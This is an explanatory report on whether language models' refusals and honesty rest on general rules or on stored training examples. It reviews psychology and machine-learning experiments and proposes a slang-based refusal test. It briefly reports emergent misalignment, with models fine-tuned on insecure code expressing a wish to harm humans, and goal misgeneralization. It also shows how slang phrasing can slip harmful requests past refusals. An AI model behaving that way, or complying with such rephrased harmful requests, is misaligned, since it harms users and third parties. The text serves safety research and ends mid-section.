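# How to Tell Whether a Model's Safe Behavior Rests on a General Rule or on Stored Examples

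## Two ways a model could have learned to behave safely

A large language model learns from a large amount of text to predict how a document continues. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. Part of this training is meant to make the model decline requests for help with serious harm, tell the truth, and behave well in situations that nobody described in advance. The model can learn a general rule, such as "refuse if the request is harmful", or it can learn to treat each new request like the training requests that most resemble it. Both kinds of model respond the same way to familiar requests but differently to unfamiliar ones, which a model in public use receives constantly.

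Psychologists have long argued over whether people rely on general rules or stored examples. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, set out to decide between the two and ended up agreeing that both probably occur. They warn that successful generalization doesn't show which mechanism produced it. In their example, someone bitten by a German Shepherd may grow nervous around other big dogs, either because they have formed a belief about big dogs or only because they remember the one that bit them.

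### How training produces refusals and honest answers

Training has two broad stages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pre-training as the stage in which the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum conversations, and so picks up facts, patterns of reasoning and a sense of how different people talk. Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its responses in dialogue better fit what the developer wants.

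Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example inputs paired with desired responses. For example, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) generated 5,000 prompts relevant to each of 66 values, sampled responses steered toward that value, discarded those that failed to express it, and fine-tuned models on the rest. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a person or another program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer has to recognize better responses, but nobody has to write an ideal one.

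A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples that pair such requests with polite refusals. The developer also includes harmless requests with useful answers, since a model that saw only refusals might refuse everything, including harmless requests (over-refusal). To train honesty, the developer can similarly pair questions that have no known answer with admissions of not knowing, or give confident made-up answers low scores.

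Suppose a model is trained on four examples. It learns to refuse "How do I make a pipe bomb?" and "Which knife kills fastest?", and to answer "How do I get wax out of a carpet?" and "What can I cook for eight people?" The rules "refuse if harmful" and "refuse if a weapon is mentioned" both fit all four examples. A learner with no rule could also fit them by comparing each new request with these four. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) explains that data never fully determine what a learner will do with inputs it has not seen. The rest depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to extend what it has learned in some ways and not in others. Thousands more examples would help only if some of them distinguished between these possibilities, such as a harmless question about knives, which should be answered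 under the first rule and refused under the second.

### What counts as a rule and what counts as an exemplar

In this report, a rule is a way of deciding that uses only the few features that matter. A stored exemplar is a training example whose trace in the model shapes its response to similar inputs, though the model need not keep a literal copy. Dasgupta and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between rule-based decisions, which rely on the minimal features that separate the categories, and exemplar-based decisions, which rely on similarity across many or all features.

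A learner with a rule differs from one that relies on resemblance mainly in ignoring features outside the rule. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* illustrates this with a category whose members all have a triangle at the side. Adding other features, such as color, does not change which items belong to the category, but it does change how much a new item resembles the training items. A learner that relies on resemblance will therefore treat some members differently from others, while a learner with the rule treats them alike. The partial-exposure test uses this difference by presenting familiar features in a new combination.

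Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, distinguish rules from stored examples by how a learner matches a new item to what it already knows. A rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" either applies or doesn't, and it leaves out almost everything else about the particular animal. Comparing the animal with a remembered dog involves two detailed descriptions, which can match to varying degrees. The same knowledge can be used either way. "Monkeys like bananas" works as a rule when applied to a particular monkey, and as a remembered case when someone guesses from it that gorillas like bananas too. So a model with an internal concept of harm does not necessarily follow a rule about harm, since it might use the concept as one more feature for comparing requests.

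### The standard similarity model

Psychology has an exact version of the exemplar idea, the generalized context model. Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988), places each remembered example at a point in a space whose dimensions are the features people perceive. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

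The constant c governs how fast similarity dies away, as *Model-based fMRI reveals dissimilarity processes underlying base rate neglect* explains; Nosofsky's formula amounts to setting it at 1. The probability of a response is then the share of total similarity that its own examples contribute. For refusals:

P(refuse) = summed similarity to refused examples ÷ summed similarity to all examples

An example that came up several times in training counts several times.

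Suppose a user asks "How do I make a bath bomb?", a harmless question about a fizzing bath product. Say this question is at distance 1 from the refused pipe-bomb question and distance 3 from the answered carpet question. If we set c = 1 and ignore the other examples, its similarity to the refused question is exp(−1), about 0.368, and its similarity to the answered one is exp(−3), about 0.050. The exemplar learner therefore refuses with probability 0.368 ÷ (0.368 + 0.050), or about 88%. A learner with the rule "refuse if harmful" answers the question, provided it knows what a bath bomb is.

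The distances are made up, but they show how new examples change the 88%. Adding a second refused example at distance 1 raises it to 94%. Adding instead a single answered question about bath salts, at distance 0.5, lowers it from 88% to 36%. The drop is this large because the exponential lets the closest examples dominate the sum, as *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* points out. Neither addition should affect a learner that already has the rule.

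*Is Generalization General?* contrasts the exemplar model, in which more examples of a category broaden generalization, with a Bayesian theory in which they narrow it. The Bayesian learner favors the smallest category that covers the examples, because a broader one would by now have produced examples outside that boundary. A developer who adds thousands of refusals about explosives to the training data might therefore make an exemplar learner refuse more requests about bath bombs and a Bayesian learner refuse fewer.

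Distance is hard to define because similarity depends on context. The chapter *The generalized context model* (2012) illustrates this with humans and mannequins, which are much alike in appearance but very unlike in whether they are alive. Versions of that chapter's model handle this with attention weights, which stretch the dimensions that matter for the task. If all the weight went to harmfulness, the bath-bomb question would be close to the carpet question, and the exemplar learner would answer it, just as the rule learner does. So the claim that a model relies on exemplars has little content until someone specifies in advance which features count toward similarity.

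Stored examples alone can produce behavior that seems to require an abstraction. In an experiment by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth that Nosofsky reanalyzed, people learned to sort descriptions of individuals (age, education, marital status) into two clubs. Afterwards they classified the most typical description for each club most confidently, although they had never seen it, but the descriptions they recognized best were ones they had seen often. Other psychologists concluded that the learners had stored something abstract alongside the examples. Nosofsky reproduced both patterns with a model that used only stored examples and had one adjustable number. Its rank correlations with people's ratings were 0.95 and 0.94. In this model, the typical description does well because it resembles many members of its own club and few members of the other. Similarly, if a language model firmly refuses a textbook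 case of a harmful request that never appeared in its training, the refusal does not establish that the model has learned a rule.

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, ran this kind of comparison on GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public. They gave it invented adjectives and checked whether it preferred a noun in "-ity" or in "-ness". They also fitted a rule-based model and an exemplar model, the generalized context model, to the same training text. For adjectives that almost always take one ending, the two models matched GPT-J's choices equally well, at 89% for "-able" and 99.7% for "-ish". For "-ous", where English is inconsistent, the best exemplar version did slightly better, but still matched only 70% of choices, against 66% for the best rule version. For "-ive" the figures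 were 69% and 66%, a difference that was not statistically reliable. The method is more useful than these modest differences, because behavior that is uniform in the training data can't be used to tell the two accounts apart, and most safety training aims for uniform behavior.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Real policies have exceptions. A model might refuse to discuss lethal doses except when the question is how much chocolate would kill a dog. In *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces*, Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998) propose that people often learn a simple rule on one dimension and memorize a few exceptions. If each exception applied only to exact matches, the rule and its exceptions would together just be a longer rule. In Nosofsky and Palmeri's model, though, whether an exception applies depends on similarity. Someone who has learned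 that a circle 5 mm across with a line at 46 degrees is an exception will probably treat a 5.1 mm circle with a line at 46.3 degrees the same way. An AI model that learned like this would use both its rule and its stored examples to respond to a question about chocolate and cats.

In the same work, the rule-plus-exception model and the exemplar model fitted the averaged answers from an earlier experiment about equally well. But the rule-plus-exception model reproduced the pattern of each person's answers across seven new items reasonably well, while the exemplar model did so very poorly. An overall refusal rate is also an average, so it can hide differences in how a model treats individual requests.

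Following a rule also requires some memorization. To add 42 and 57 by the school method, one must know by heart that 2 + 7 = 9 and 4 + 5 = 9. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) calls such items unit rules, and counts a model as rule-based if the set it needs is finite and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover it. A hundred single-digit sums, with carrying, are enough to add numbers of any length, whereas a learner that memorizes whole sums needs a new entry for every pair of numbers. The criterion applies well enough to refusal. A model needs to memorize which chemicals are poisonous, and if it lacks one of these facts it will make a mistake even if it has learned the rule. But a model that must memorize each phrasing of a request for poison has no rule, because no training set could cover all the phrasings.

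Some psychologists deny that following a rule and judging by similarity are two kinds of process. They place both on a continuum of similarity judgments, from rules, which use one feature or very few, to overall similarity, which uses most features and weights them about equally. Dasgupta and colleagues apply this continuum to neural networks. On a simple task with one relevant and one irrelevant feature, their small networks fell between a linear model, which ignored the irrelevant feature, and a similarity-based model. Larger networks were closer to the similarity-based model.

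Some researchers criticize the idea of a continuum between rules and similarity. Dominey (2005), in *The discontinuity between rules and similarity*, objects that its defenders should produce a single mechanism that covers the whole range. Marcus (2005), in *Opposites detract*, argues that rules and similarity do not conflict, so one domain of thought can use either or both. An experiment by Casale and colleagues, described by Taylor and colleagues, also provides some evidence of a break. People who had learned a task with an easily stated rule could apply it to stimuli well outside the range they had trained on, but people did not do this on a task whose boundary was hard to put into words. Most behavioral tests of language models can be run without settling this question, because they measure how much features that should not matter affect the response, and that effect may well be partial.

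Hahn and Chater raise a more radical objection. A system follows a rule, rather than merely conforming to one, only if it contains a representation of the rule that affects what it does. Planets conform to Newton's laws without representing them. Standard neural networks, they argued, contain neither stored rules nor stored past inputs. Similar inputs produce similar outputs without any comparison taking place, just as similar rocks make similar splashes. If they are right, a safe model may be neither following a rule nor comparing new inputs with stored examples.

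As applied to exemplars, the objection now looks weaker than it did in 1998. Language models retain a considerable amount of their training data in their parameters, as Hofmann and colleagues note. One can also define reliance on examples by its effects, as Hu and colleagues do. They count a model as case-based if removing similar training examples damages its performance on the test item, even if it retrieves nothing from a database. The objection remains strong for rules. Good behavior on every new request anyone tries would show that a model conforms to a rule, but showing that it follows one requires evidence about what happens inside the network.

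### Four explanations of the same good record

A model that behaves safely may have learned the intended rule or stored examples. It may also have learned a different rule that fits the same data, or adopted a character who behaves well. Suppose that in training every refused request was harmful and mentioned a weapon, and every answered request was harmless and didn't mention one. All four kinds of model would respond correctly to every training request. The table gives their likely responses to out-of-distribution requests, which differ in kind from those seen in training.

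| New request | Rule: refuse if harmful | Rule: refuse if a weapon is mentioned | Stored exemplars | Adopted character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where can I see medieval swords? | Answers | Refuses | Depends on whether weapon requests or travel questions lie nearer | Answers, if the character is sensible |
| How do I empty my grandmother's bank account without her noticing? | Refuses | Answers | Probably answers, if ordinary banking questions lie nearest | Refuses, if the character is decent |
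| A poem that asks for bomb instructions | Refuses | Refuses | Depends on whether bomb requests or answered poems lie nearer | Refuses, unless the poem changes the character |

A model that has learned the intended rule also applies it to kinds of harm that no training example covered. It errs mainly when it fails to recognize a harm, so teaching it more about the world should make it safer.

That remedy can backfire with the weapon rule. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem, in which a learned program competently pursues an unintended goal that worked well in training but works badly in new situations, even though the developer specified the right goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the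 level, which nearly always got it the coin in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes such failures from incompetence because measures that usually improve generalization may not reduce them, or may make them worse. A model that gets better at spotting weapons will refuse the sword question more reliably. It will also pass any test that checks only whether a model uses a rule, so passing doesn't show that the rule is the right one.

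If a model relies on stored examples, its safety depends on which situations those examples cover. Its behavior is dependable on requests similar to its training examples and hard to predict on others. A developer who finds a failure can usually fix it by training on a few similar examples, but the fix is also local. Examples about grandmothers' bank accounts may do little to change how the model handles a request to forge a landlord's signature.

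In pre-training, a model learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Marks and colleagues, who proposed the adopted-character explanation, argue that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. This would explain emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. For example, models trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests later expressed a desire to harm humans. Neither a rule about code nor surface similarity to programming questions would be likely to explain those responses.

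Other evidence for the character account is more ambiguous. When researchers kept the insecure code but rewrote the prompts to ask for it openly, the broad misbehavior did not appear. Marks and colleagues reason that writing insecure code on request does not reflect badly on the writer. But an exemplar account can also explain this result, because the rewritten prompts make the bad examples less similar to ordinary requests. An experiment by Berglund and colleagues is harder for an exemplar account to explain. They trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though this training had included no demonstration of a German reply.

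Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. If it is even partly right, safe behavior could extend well beyond the training examples, but so could the damage from a few careless ones. For example, training a model on a batch of sloppy medical answers might make it less likely to refuse requests about weapons.

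## Testing with new combinations of familiar features

A test can distinguish a general rule from stored examples only if it uses new requests on which the two lead to different answers. Psychologists have written such test items since the 1970s, and computer scientists later adapted their designs to neural networks.

### Problems on which each rule fails differently

In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler described four rules that children might use to predict the movement of a balance scale. A child sees blocks on pegs on both arms of the scale and says which side will go down, or whether the scale will stay level. A child who uses Rule I looks only at the number of blocks. Rule II also uses distance from the center, but only when the numbers are equal. A child who uses Rule III always considers both, and guesses when one side has more blocks but the other side's blocks are farther from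 the center. Rule IV, the correct method, multiplies the number of blocks on each side by their distance from the center and compares the products. Other researchers later proposed an addition rule, which adds number and distance instead of multiplying them.

Siegler sorted the problems into types so that each rule would produce its own pattern of errors. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, give the percentage of correct answers to expect from each rule on ten types of problem, including these four:

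| Problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Addition rule | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blocks, unequal distances | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Number and distance conflict; the side with more blocks goes down; adding gives the wrong answer | 100 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| Number and distance conflict; the side with the greater distance goes down; adding gives the right answer | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
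| Number and distance conflict; the side with the greater distance goes down; adding gives the wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 100 |

A total score would be a poor guide to what a child understands, because a child who moves from Rule II to Rule III gets worse at problems where the side with more blocks goes down.

The choice of problems also matters. With two blocks at distance 4 on the left and three blocks at distance 1 on the right, the products are 8 and 3 and the sums are 6 and 4, so a child who adds blocks and distance instead of multiplying them still gets the right answer. With five blocks at distance 1 on the left and two at distance 3 on the right, the products are 5 and 6 but the sums are 6 and 5, so the same child gets it wrong. Without problems of this second kind, a tester would credit the child with the correct rule.

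If children follow a rule, they should also do equally well on all problems of one type, whatever the exact numbers. Hofman and colleagues checked this in two sets of data. On a paper test taken by 779 children, a model based on distinct rules fitted best, and 36% of the children responded only to the number of blocks. In an online game with a 20-second limit, feedback and rewards, children tended to do better when the two products were further apart. The researchers found four groups among these players, none of which matched Rule I, II or IV. The online players were younger on average, so time pressure and rewards may not explain the whole difference. Still, a language model that looks rule-based on short, clean test prompts may not look that way in a long conversation.

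An error pattern that matches a rule does not show that the learner contains the rule. In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, Schapiro and McClelland built a neural network whose answers moved between the patterns of Rule I and Rule II, although nobody had programmed either rule into it. Hahn and Chater's distinction between following a rule and conforming to one applies to every behavioral test of this sort.

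### People who know the rule and still use examples

In 1991 Allen and Brooks gave people a rule that always gave the right answer and tested whether remembered examples would influence them anyway. *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* (Thibaut and Gelaes, 2006) describes the design. Participants sorted drawings of imaginary animals into Builders and Diggers. An animal was a Builder if it had at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. After practicing on eight animals, participants saw eight new ones, each identical to a practice animal except that it had gained or lost its spots. This change put half of the new animals in the opposite category from the practice animals they closely resembled, and left the other half in the same category.

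The rule classifies all the new animals correctly, but people were slower or less accurate on the ones that resembled an animal from the other category. They would have gotten all of these wrong if they had relied on resemblance alone, and found them no harder than the rest if they had relied on the rule alone. The results fell in between, which suggests that people used both.

Thibaut and Gelaes suspected that some animals were harder to classify under the rule than others. An animal with all three Builder features, or none, is easy to classify because any two features are enough, and none of the misleading animals were of this kind. Also, if people checked the features in the order the rule listed them, the first two were always enough for the other animals and never enough for the misleading ones. When Thibaut and Gelaes controlled for both problems in an experiment with 24 students, the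 effect disappeared. It returned when they changed the animals' body shape instead of their spots, which left the new animals looking more like the old ones.

Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, found that similarity affected errors and response times under stricter conditions. Their rules were simple and perfectly predictive, the similarity lay entirely in features that the rule ignored, and attending to it could only make performance worse. The effect therefore seems real, though it may depend on close resemblance. The dispute is also a warning for anyone testing refusals, because a harmful request that resembles harmless ones may simply be harder to recognize as harmful.

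### Beyond the trained range

Another design tests people on values more extreme than any they trained on. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, showed participants bars of different lengths and taught them to respond to each with a bar of another length. The correct length was a linear, exponential or quadratic function of the length shown. When tested on new lengths, participants gave responses well beyond those in training. A learner that only repeats the responses of the nearest stored examples could not do this.

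*Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) describes a later version by McDaniel and colleagues, in which the function was V-shaped and training covered only inputs near the point of the V. Suppose the correct output is the input's distance from 50 and training covers inputs from 40 to 60, so that no training output exceeds 10. Given an input of 80, a learner with the rule answers 30, while a learner that relies on examples answers with about 10. In the experiment, everyone did well on new inputs inside the trained range, but only some people extrapolated outside it. In related studies, university students who extrapolated and those who didn't performed equally well on exam questions about material they had already seen, but the extrapolators did better on questions that required applying it to something new.

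Herzog and Goldwater gave people five such tasks and found a general leaning toward rules or examples that was unrelated to working memory. But they note that people can use both strategies, and simple instructions can apparently switch them from one to the other. A single result for a language model might similarly depend on how the tester phrases the prompt.

Extrapolation requires a feature that varies in amount. Requests to a language model mostly differ in features that are either present or absent, such as a harmful purpose or a fictional setting. To test these, a tester can instead combine familiar features in ways that never occurred in training.

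### The three training conditions

Dasgupta and colleagues developed such a test for any system that learns to classify. It involves one feature that determines the label and another, the distractor, that does not. In their illustration, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The tester keeps green circles out of training altogether and trains the learner separately on three sets of objects:

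- **Cue conflict:** green diamonds (dax) and purple circles (fep).
- **Zero shot:** green diamonds (dax) and purple diamonds (fep). There are no circles.
- **Partial exposure:** green diamonds (dax), purple diamonds (fep) and purple circles (fep).

The sets are the same size, and each contains equal numbers of daxes and feps. After training, the tester presents a green circle, for which the correct answer is "dax".

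In the cue-conflict condition, color and shape predict the label equally well, so either answer is reasonable. The learner's choice shows which feature it picks up more easily. Dasgupta and colleagues call this preference feature-level bias and measure it as accuracy minus 50%.

After zero-shot training, both kinds of learner should answer correctly. One that has the color rule applies it, while one that compares examples finds that the green circle shares its color with the green diamonds and has nothing in common with the purple ones.

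Partial exposure is the condition that separates them. Since diamonds and circles can both be feps, a learner with a rule can conclude that shape doesn't matter, and it still answers "dax". For a learner that compares examples, the green circle now has as much in common with the purple circles as with the green diamonds. In the simplest case it is indifferent between the two labels. The measure follows directly:

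exemplar bias = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

Both accuracies are for the combination the tester held out. A value of zero indicates a rule, and larger values indicate more reliance on examples. The purple circles fit the color rule, so a learner that already sorts by color has nothing to correct when it sees them. If its accuracy falls anyway, it has used more features than it needed.

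Dasgupta and colleagues checked the measure on models whose behavior they already understood. Their linear model had an exemplar bias of zero. The bias rose when they added the combination of the two features as another feature. It returned to zero when they also applied a penalty for using many features.

### Film reviews and faces

In 2022 Dasgupta and colleagues applied the protocol to a small text network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The distractor was the word "film", which occurs in about half of the reviews and is equally common in positive and negative ones. After zero-shot training, the network classified 84% of the held-out reviews correctly, although its training data had not included the word. After partial exposure it classified 30.1% correctly, which gives an exemplar bias of 0.54.

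That figure probably overstates how much the network relies on examples. A learner that gave both features equal weight would fall to about 50%, but this one fell well below that, apparently because the presence of one word was much easier for the network to learn than the sentiment of a review. Its accuracy in the cue-conflict test was only 19.7%.

The experiments on photographs of faces deal with this problem. Dasgupta and colleagues trained image networks of various sizes on six pairs of features, such as whether the person was male and whether the mouth was open. The exemplar bias was larger for pairs in which the distractor was easier to learn. But it remained above zero after they adjusted for this difference, and partial exposure did not do significantly better than zero-shot training for any pair.

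In one of these experiments, a network learned to distinguish men from women without seeing any blond men in training. It classified 75% of blond men correctly when its training included no blond people at all, and 60% when it included blond women. When the task was to recognize blond hair, leaving non-blond men out of training raised accuracy on blond men from 50% to 68%.

A skeptic could say that partial exposure simply teaches a misleading correlation. Circles occur only among feps, so shape carries some information about the label. If a is the share of one class that has the distractor, b is the share of the other class, and m is the average of a and b, then:

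correlation = (a − b)/2 ÷ √(m(1 − m))

In partial exposure, a is 0.5 and b is 0, which gives a correlation of 0.58. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore trained face networks on another mixture with the same correlation, in which a was 0.825 and b was 0.25. The gap relative to zero-shot training almost vanished, so the strength of the correlation alone can't explain the gap in partial exposure.

However, when b is 0.25, the control's training data also include examples of the combination that the partial-exposure condition holds out. A learner that relies heavily on close examples should benefit a lot from these, so the result fits the exemplar explanation. It would also fit almost any learner that does better on combinations it has seen before. The control rules out a simple sensitivity to correlation, but it provides less support for the use of stored examples in particular.

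### Information in weights and in the prompt

A language model can learn from examples during training, which changes its weights, or from examples in its prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test on both kinds of learning, using transformers, the type of network on which language models are built.

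Chan and colleagues first trained small transformers from scratch on artificial stimuli. When the examples were in the training data, the networks generalized entirely by rule. When the examples were in the prompt, the networks chose the label that fitted the rule and the label of the other similar example equally often. The prompts also contained a third label, so the researchers could distinguish this even split from random guessing.

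The first of these findings seems to conflict with the film and face results, where networks also learned through their weights but relied on examples. The architectures differed, but so did the stimuli. Chan and colleagues built each stimulus from two separate strings of numbers, one for each feature, both equally easy to learn. Harmful intent in a request depends on the meaning of the whole text rather than a separate part of it, as sentiment does in a film review, so I don't expect refusals to be as cleanly rule-based as the artificial task suggests.

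Chan and colleagues then tested language models trained on ordinary web text by putting examples in the prompt. The features were words for colors and shapes, and the labels were nonsense words. A model with 70 billion parameters generalized partly by rule, one with 7 billion did so less, and one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on the examples. In the transformers trained on artificial data, greater size alone did not make generalization more rule-based, but training on sequences that required a rule did. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains a lot of rule-like structure, which only larger models pick up.

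Current models are far more capable than these. If the trend continued, they would rely on rules even more when they learn from a prompt, but three model sizes are weak evidence for that prediction. Chan and colleagues also did not test how large language models generalize from information in their weights, where most safety training has its effect, because that would have required controlling the training data and retraining on a large scale.

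### A version for refusals

Neither group tested refusals, but the protocol is easy to adapt to them. Harmful intent determines the label, and slang is the distractor. The held-out combination is harmful requests in slang, such as "tryna get in my ex's phone on the low, how". A developer takes a model with no safety training and fine-tunes a separate copy on each of three sets of 2,000 requests, pairing harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with answers.

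The exemplar model from psychology gives a prediction for each copy. Suppose two requests are at distance 0 if they match in both harmfulness and slang, 2 if they differ in only one, and 4 if they differ in both. With c = 1, the similarities are about 1, 0.135 and 0.018.

| Condition | Harmful requests (refused) | Harmless requests (answered) | Harmful slang requests refused by a rule learner | Harmful slang requests refused by an exemplar learner |
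|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 1,000 standard | 1,000 slang | All or none, depending on the rule | 50% |
| Zero shot | 1,000 standard | 1,000 standard | All | 88% |
| Partial exposure | 1,000 standard | 500 standard, 500 slang | All | 64% |

In the partial-exposure row, the refused examples contribute 1,000 × 0.135, or about 135. The answered examples contribute 500 × 0.135 plus 500 × 0.018, or about 77. The exemplar learner therefore refuses with probability 135 ÷ (135 + 77), or 64%. Its exemplar bias is 0.88 − 0.64 = 0.24, compared with zero for the rule learner.

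A developer could easily create the partial-exposure condition by accident. If users complain that the model refuses innocent questions in slang, the natural remedy is to add such questions to the training data with helpful answers. This doesn't weaken a rule learner's refusals, but it makes an exemplar learner more likely to comply with harmful requests in slang. The developer could fix this by putting half of the harmful training requests in slang too, which brings the refusal rate back to 88% in this example, but the same problem could recur with another dialect.

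This design avoids the main weakness of the Allen and Brooks experiment. Every copy of the model gets the same harmful slang requests, so the difficulty of the requests cannot by itself explain a difference between copies. The developer should still check that all copies refuse harmful requests in standard English equally often, since some might have become more permissive in general. Several training runs per condition would also help, because results can vary with the random starting point; Dasgupta and colleagues used 20 or 30.

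Pre-training also complicates this test. The film-review network had never seen the word "film" before partial exposure, but a language model has already read a lot of slang, both harmless and harmful, so the zero-shot condition is new only relative to safety training. A low exemplar bias might reflect what the model already knew about slang, and the model might not do as well with an unfamiliar style of writing. An invented dialect would be a cleaner distractor because the model would not have seen it in pre-training.

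### What the score leaves open

The tester has to know which features matter. A model might ignore slang but still respond to politeness, length or a fictional setting, and a test that varies only slang would miss this. Features can also occur together, so if the slang requests are shorter than the others, a drop in refusals might be a response to length. Words that trigger refusals of harmless requests are good candidates for distractors, but any list of candidates will be incomplete.

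A model with the weapon rule can also score zero if every harmful request in the experiment mentions a weapon, just as a child who adds on the balance scale can succeed if adding solves every problem in the test. In both cases, the tester has to think of the rival rules first, then choose test items on which they disagree. Hofman and colleagues similarly warn that researchers who define children's rules in advance may overlook others.

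A high score is also ambiguous, because a model that follows a rule can get one. In the slang example, the rule "refuse if the request is harmful and in standard English" fits all the partial-exposure data. A model that followed it would answer every harmful request in slang, and the protocol would count this as exemplar bias because the rule uses more features than necessary. Varying the amount of slang might help distinguish such a model from one that compares requests with stored examples. As the slang increases, the model with the rule should switch from refusing to answering at some point and treat all requests beyond it alike. A model that compares examples should change gradually, and should be most likely to answer the harmful requests that most resemble particular harmless ones from training. Retraining the model without those harmless examples would test more directly whether it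 relies on them.

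## Removing and tracing training examples

If a model refuses a request because of particular training examples, retraining it without them should change its response. If it refuses because it has learned a rule, it should still refuse, provided the remaining examples are enough to teach the rule.

Any model will fail if it loses enough training examples, because learning a rule also requires examples. The test should therefore compare removing similar examples with removing the same number of dissimilar ones. Suppose a user asks how to forge a landlord's signature. The training data contain ten refused requests about other forgeries at distance 1, plus 20 refused and 20 answered requests at distance 3. With c = 1, the exemplar model from psychology refuses with probability 82%. Removing the ten forgery requests lowers this to 50%, whereas removing ten of the distant refusals lowers it only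 to 81%. A learner with the rule "refuse if harmful" refuses in all three cases.

### Holes in arithmetic

Hu and colleagues ran this kind of test on arithmetic in 2024, mainly with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it separately on five tasks:

- ordinary addition
- addition in base 9
- modular addition, in which sums wrap around to zero at 113
- a linear formula, a + 2b + 3
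- word problems that give the number of heads and legs on a farm and ask how many rabbits and chickens there are.

For ordinary addition, the problems were all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When the model trained on a random 70% of the problems, it answered the rest perfectly. The researchers then removed a block of 441 problems, those in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, and retrained the model on everything else. It still answered correctly near the edges of the block, where it had trained on close neighbors, but it failed further inside.

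A shortage of data can't explain the hole, because the model trained on over 95% of the problems in this condition and only 70% in the other. Holes also appeared in the other tasks, in blocks at other locations, and in the larger models Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. They remained when the researchers extended the range of numbers to 500 and enlarged the block in proportion. But when the researchers shrank the block to a width of 10, so that every missing problem had close neighbors in training, GPT-2 answered every missing problem correctly. General solutions sometimes emerge long after a model has fitted its training data (a phenomenon called grokking), so the researchers also trained a model well past that point, but a wide gap between training and test accuracy remained.

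The results are harder to interpret when the model writes out its working column by column. In this setting, it solved 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which requires adding 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, a step that appears in no problem outside the removed block. Hu and colleagues count this as reliance on cases, since the model could repeat only steps it had seen. But their definition allows a rule-based learner to memorize sums of single digits with a carry, and removing the block removed one of those sums. A removal test is evidence against the use of a rule only if the remaining data contain everything needed to apply the rule.

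Hu and colleagues then gave models the rule, as a short program for column addition in the prompt, and trained them to quote each line as they applied it. The training problems had one to five digits. Llama-2-7B reached 91.1% accuracy on nine-digit sums, compared with less than 40% for a version that had only learned to write out its working. GPT-3.5, trained on only 100 examples, stayed above 95% on sums of up to 12 digits. Most of the remaining errors were mistakes in basic operations, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one, rather than choices of the wrong rule. So a model that fails to extract a rule from examples may still be able to follow one. But these models had the rule in the prompt during the test, which is easier than having to remember it.

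### When a model fills the gap

Later work showed that transformers can sometimes work out a missing case even when similar examples suggest the wrong answer. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained two-layer transformers to predict how a row of cells changes over time. A cell is on at the next step if an odd number of cells, counting itself and its two neighbors, are on now. Gray withheld the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns.

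Changing any single cell in a pattern reverses the outcome, so the patterns most like the missing one all have the opposite outcome. If distance is the number of cells that differ and c = 1, the exemplar model gives the right answer with a probability of 26%. The nearest-neighbor methods that Gray tried always gave the wrong answer. But 8 of 80 transformers learned the missing case in a short training run. When Gray trained longer on patterns where training had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

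The transformers could learn about the missing case indirectly because they predicted several steps in a row. A wrong guess about that case led to mistakes one step later, in cells whose correct values were part of the training. On a related task, none of ten transformers that predicted only one step learned the missing cases. Gray therefore refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate between examples, but the experiment does not show how often large language models do more than that. The result is also a reason to check what indirect evidence about a missing category remains in the training data.

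Leaving out a whole rule is a different kind of test. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025) did this with visual puzzles in which the solver works out what belongs in the empty space of a grid. Models did well on familiar patterns but poorly on new combinations of rules. But a learner can't be expected to apply a rule it had no chance to learn. The same problem arises with refusals, because a model might have learned separate, unconnected rules against weapons and harassment. If such a model fails to refuse requests for help with fraud, it may still be following rules, but it lacks a general rule about harm.

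### Leaving out a kind of harm

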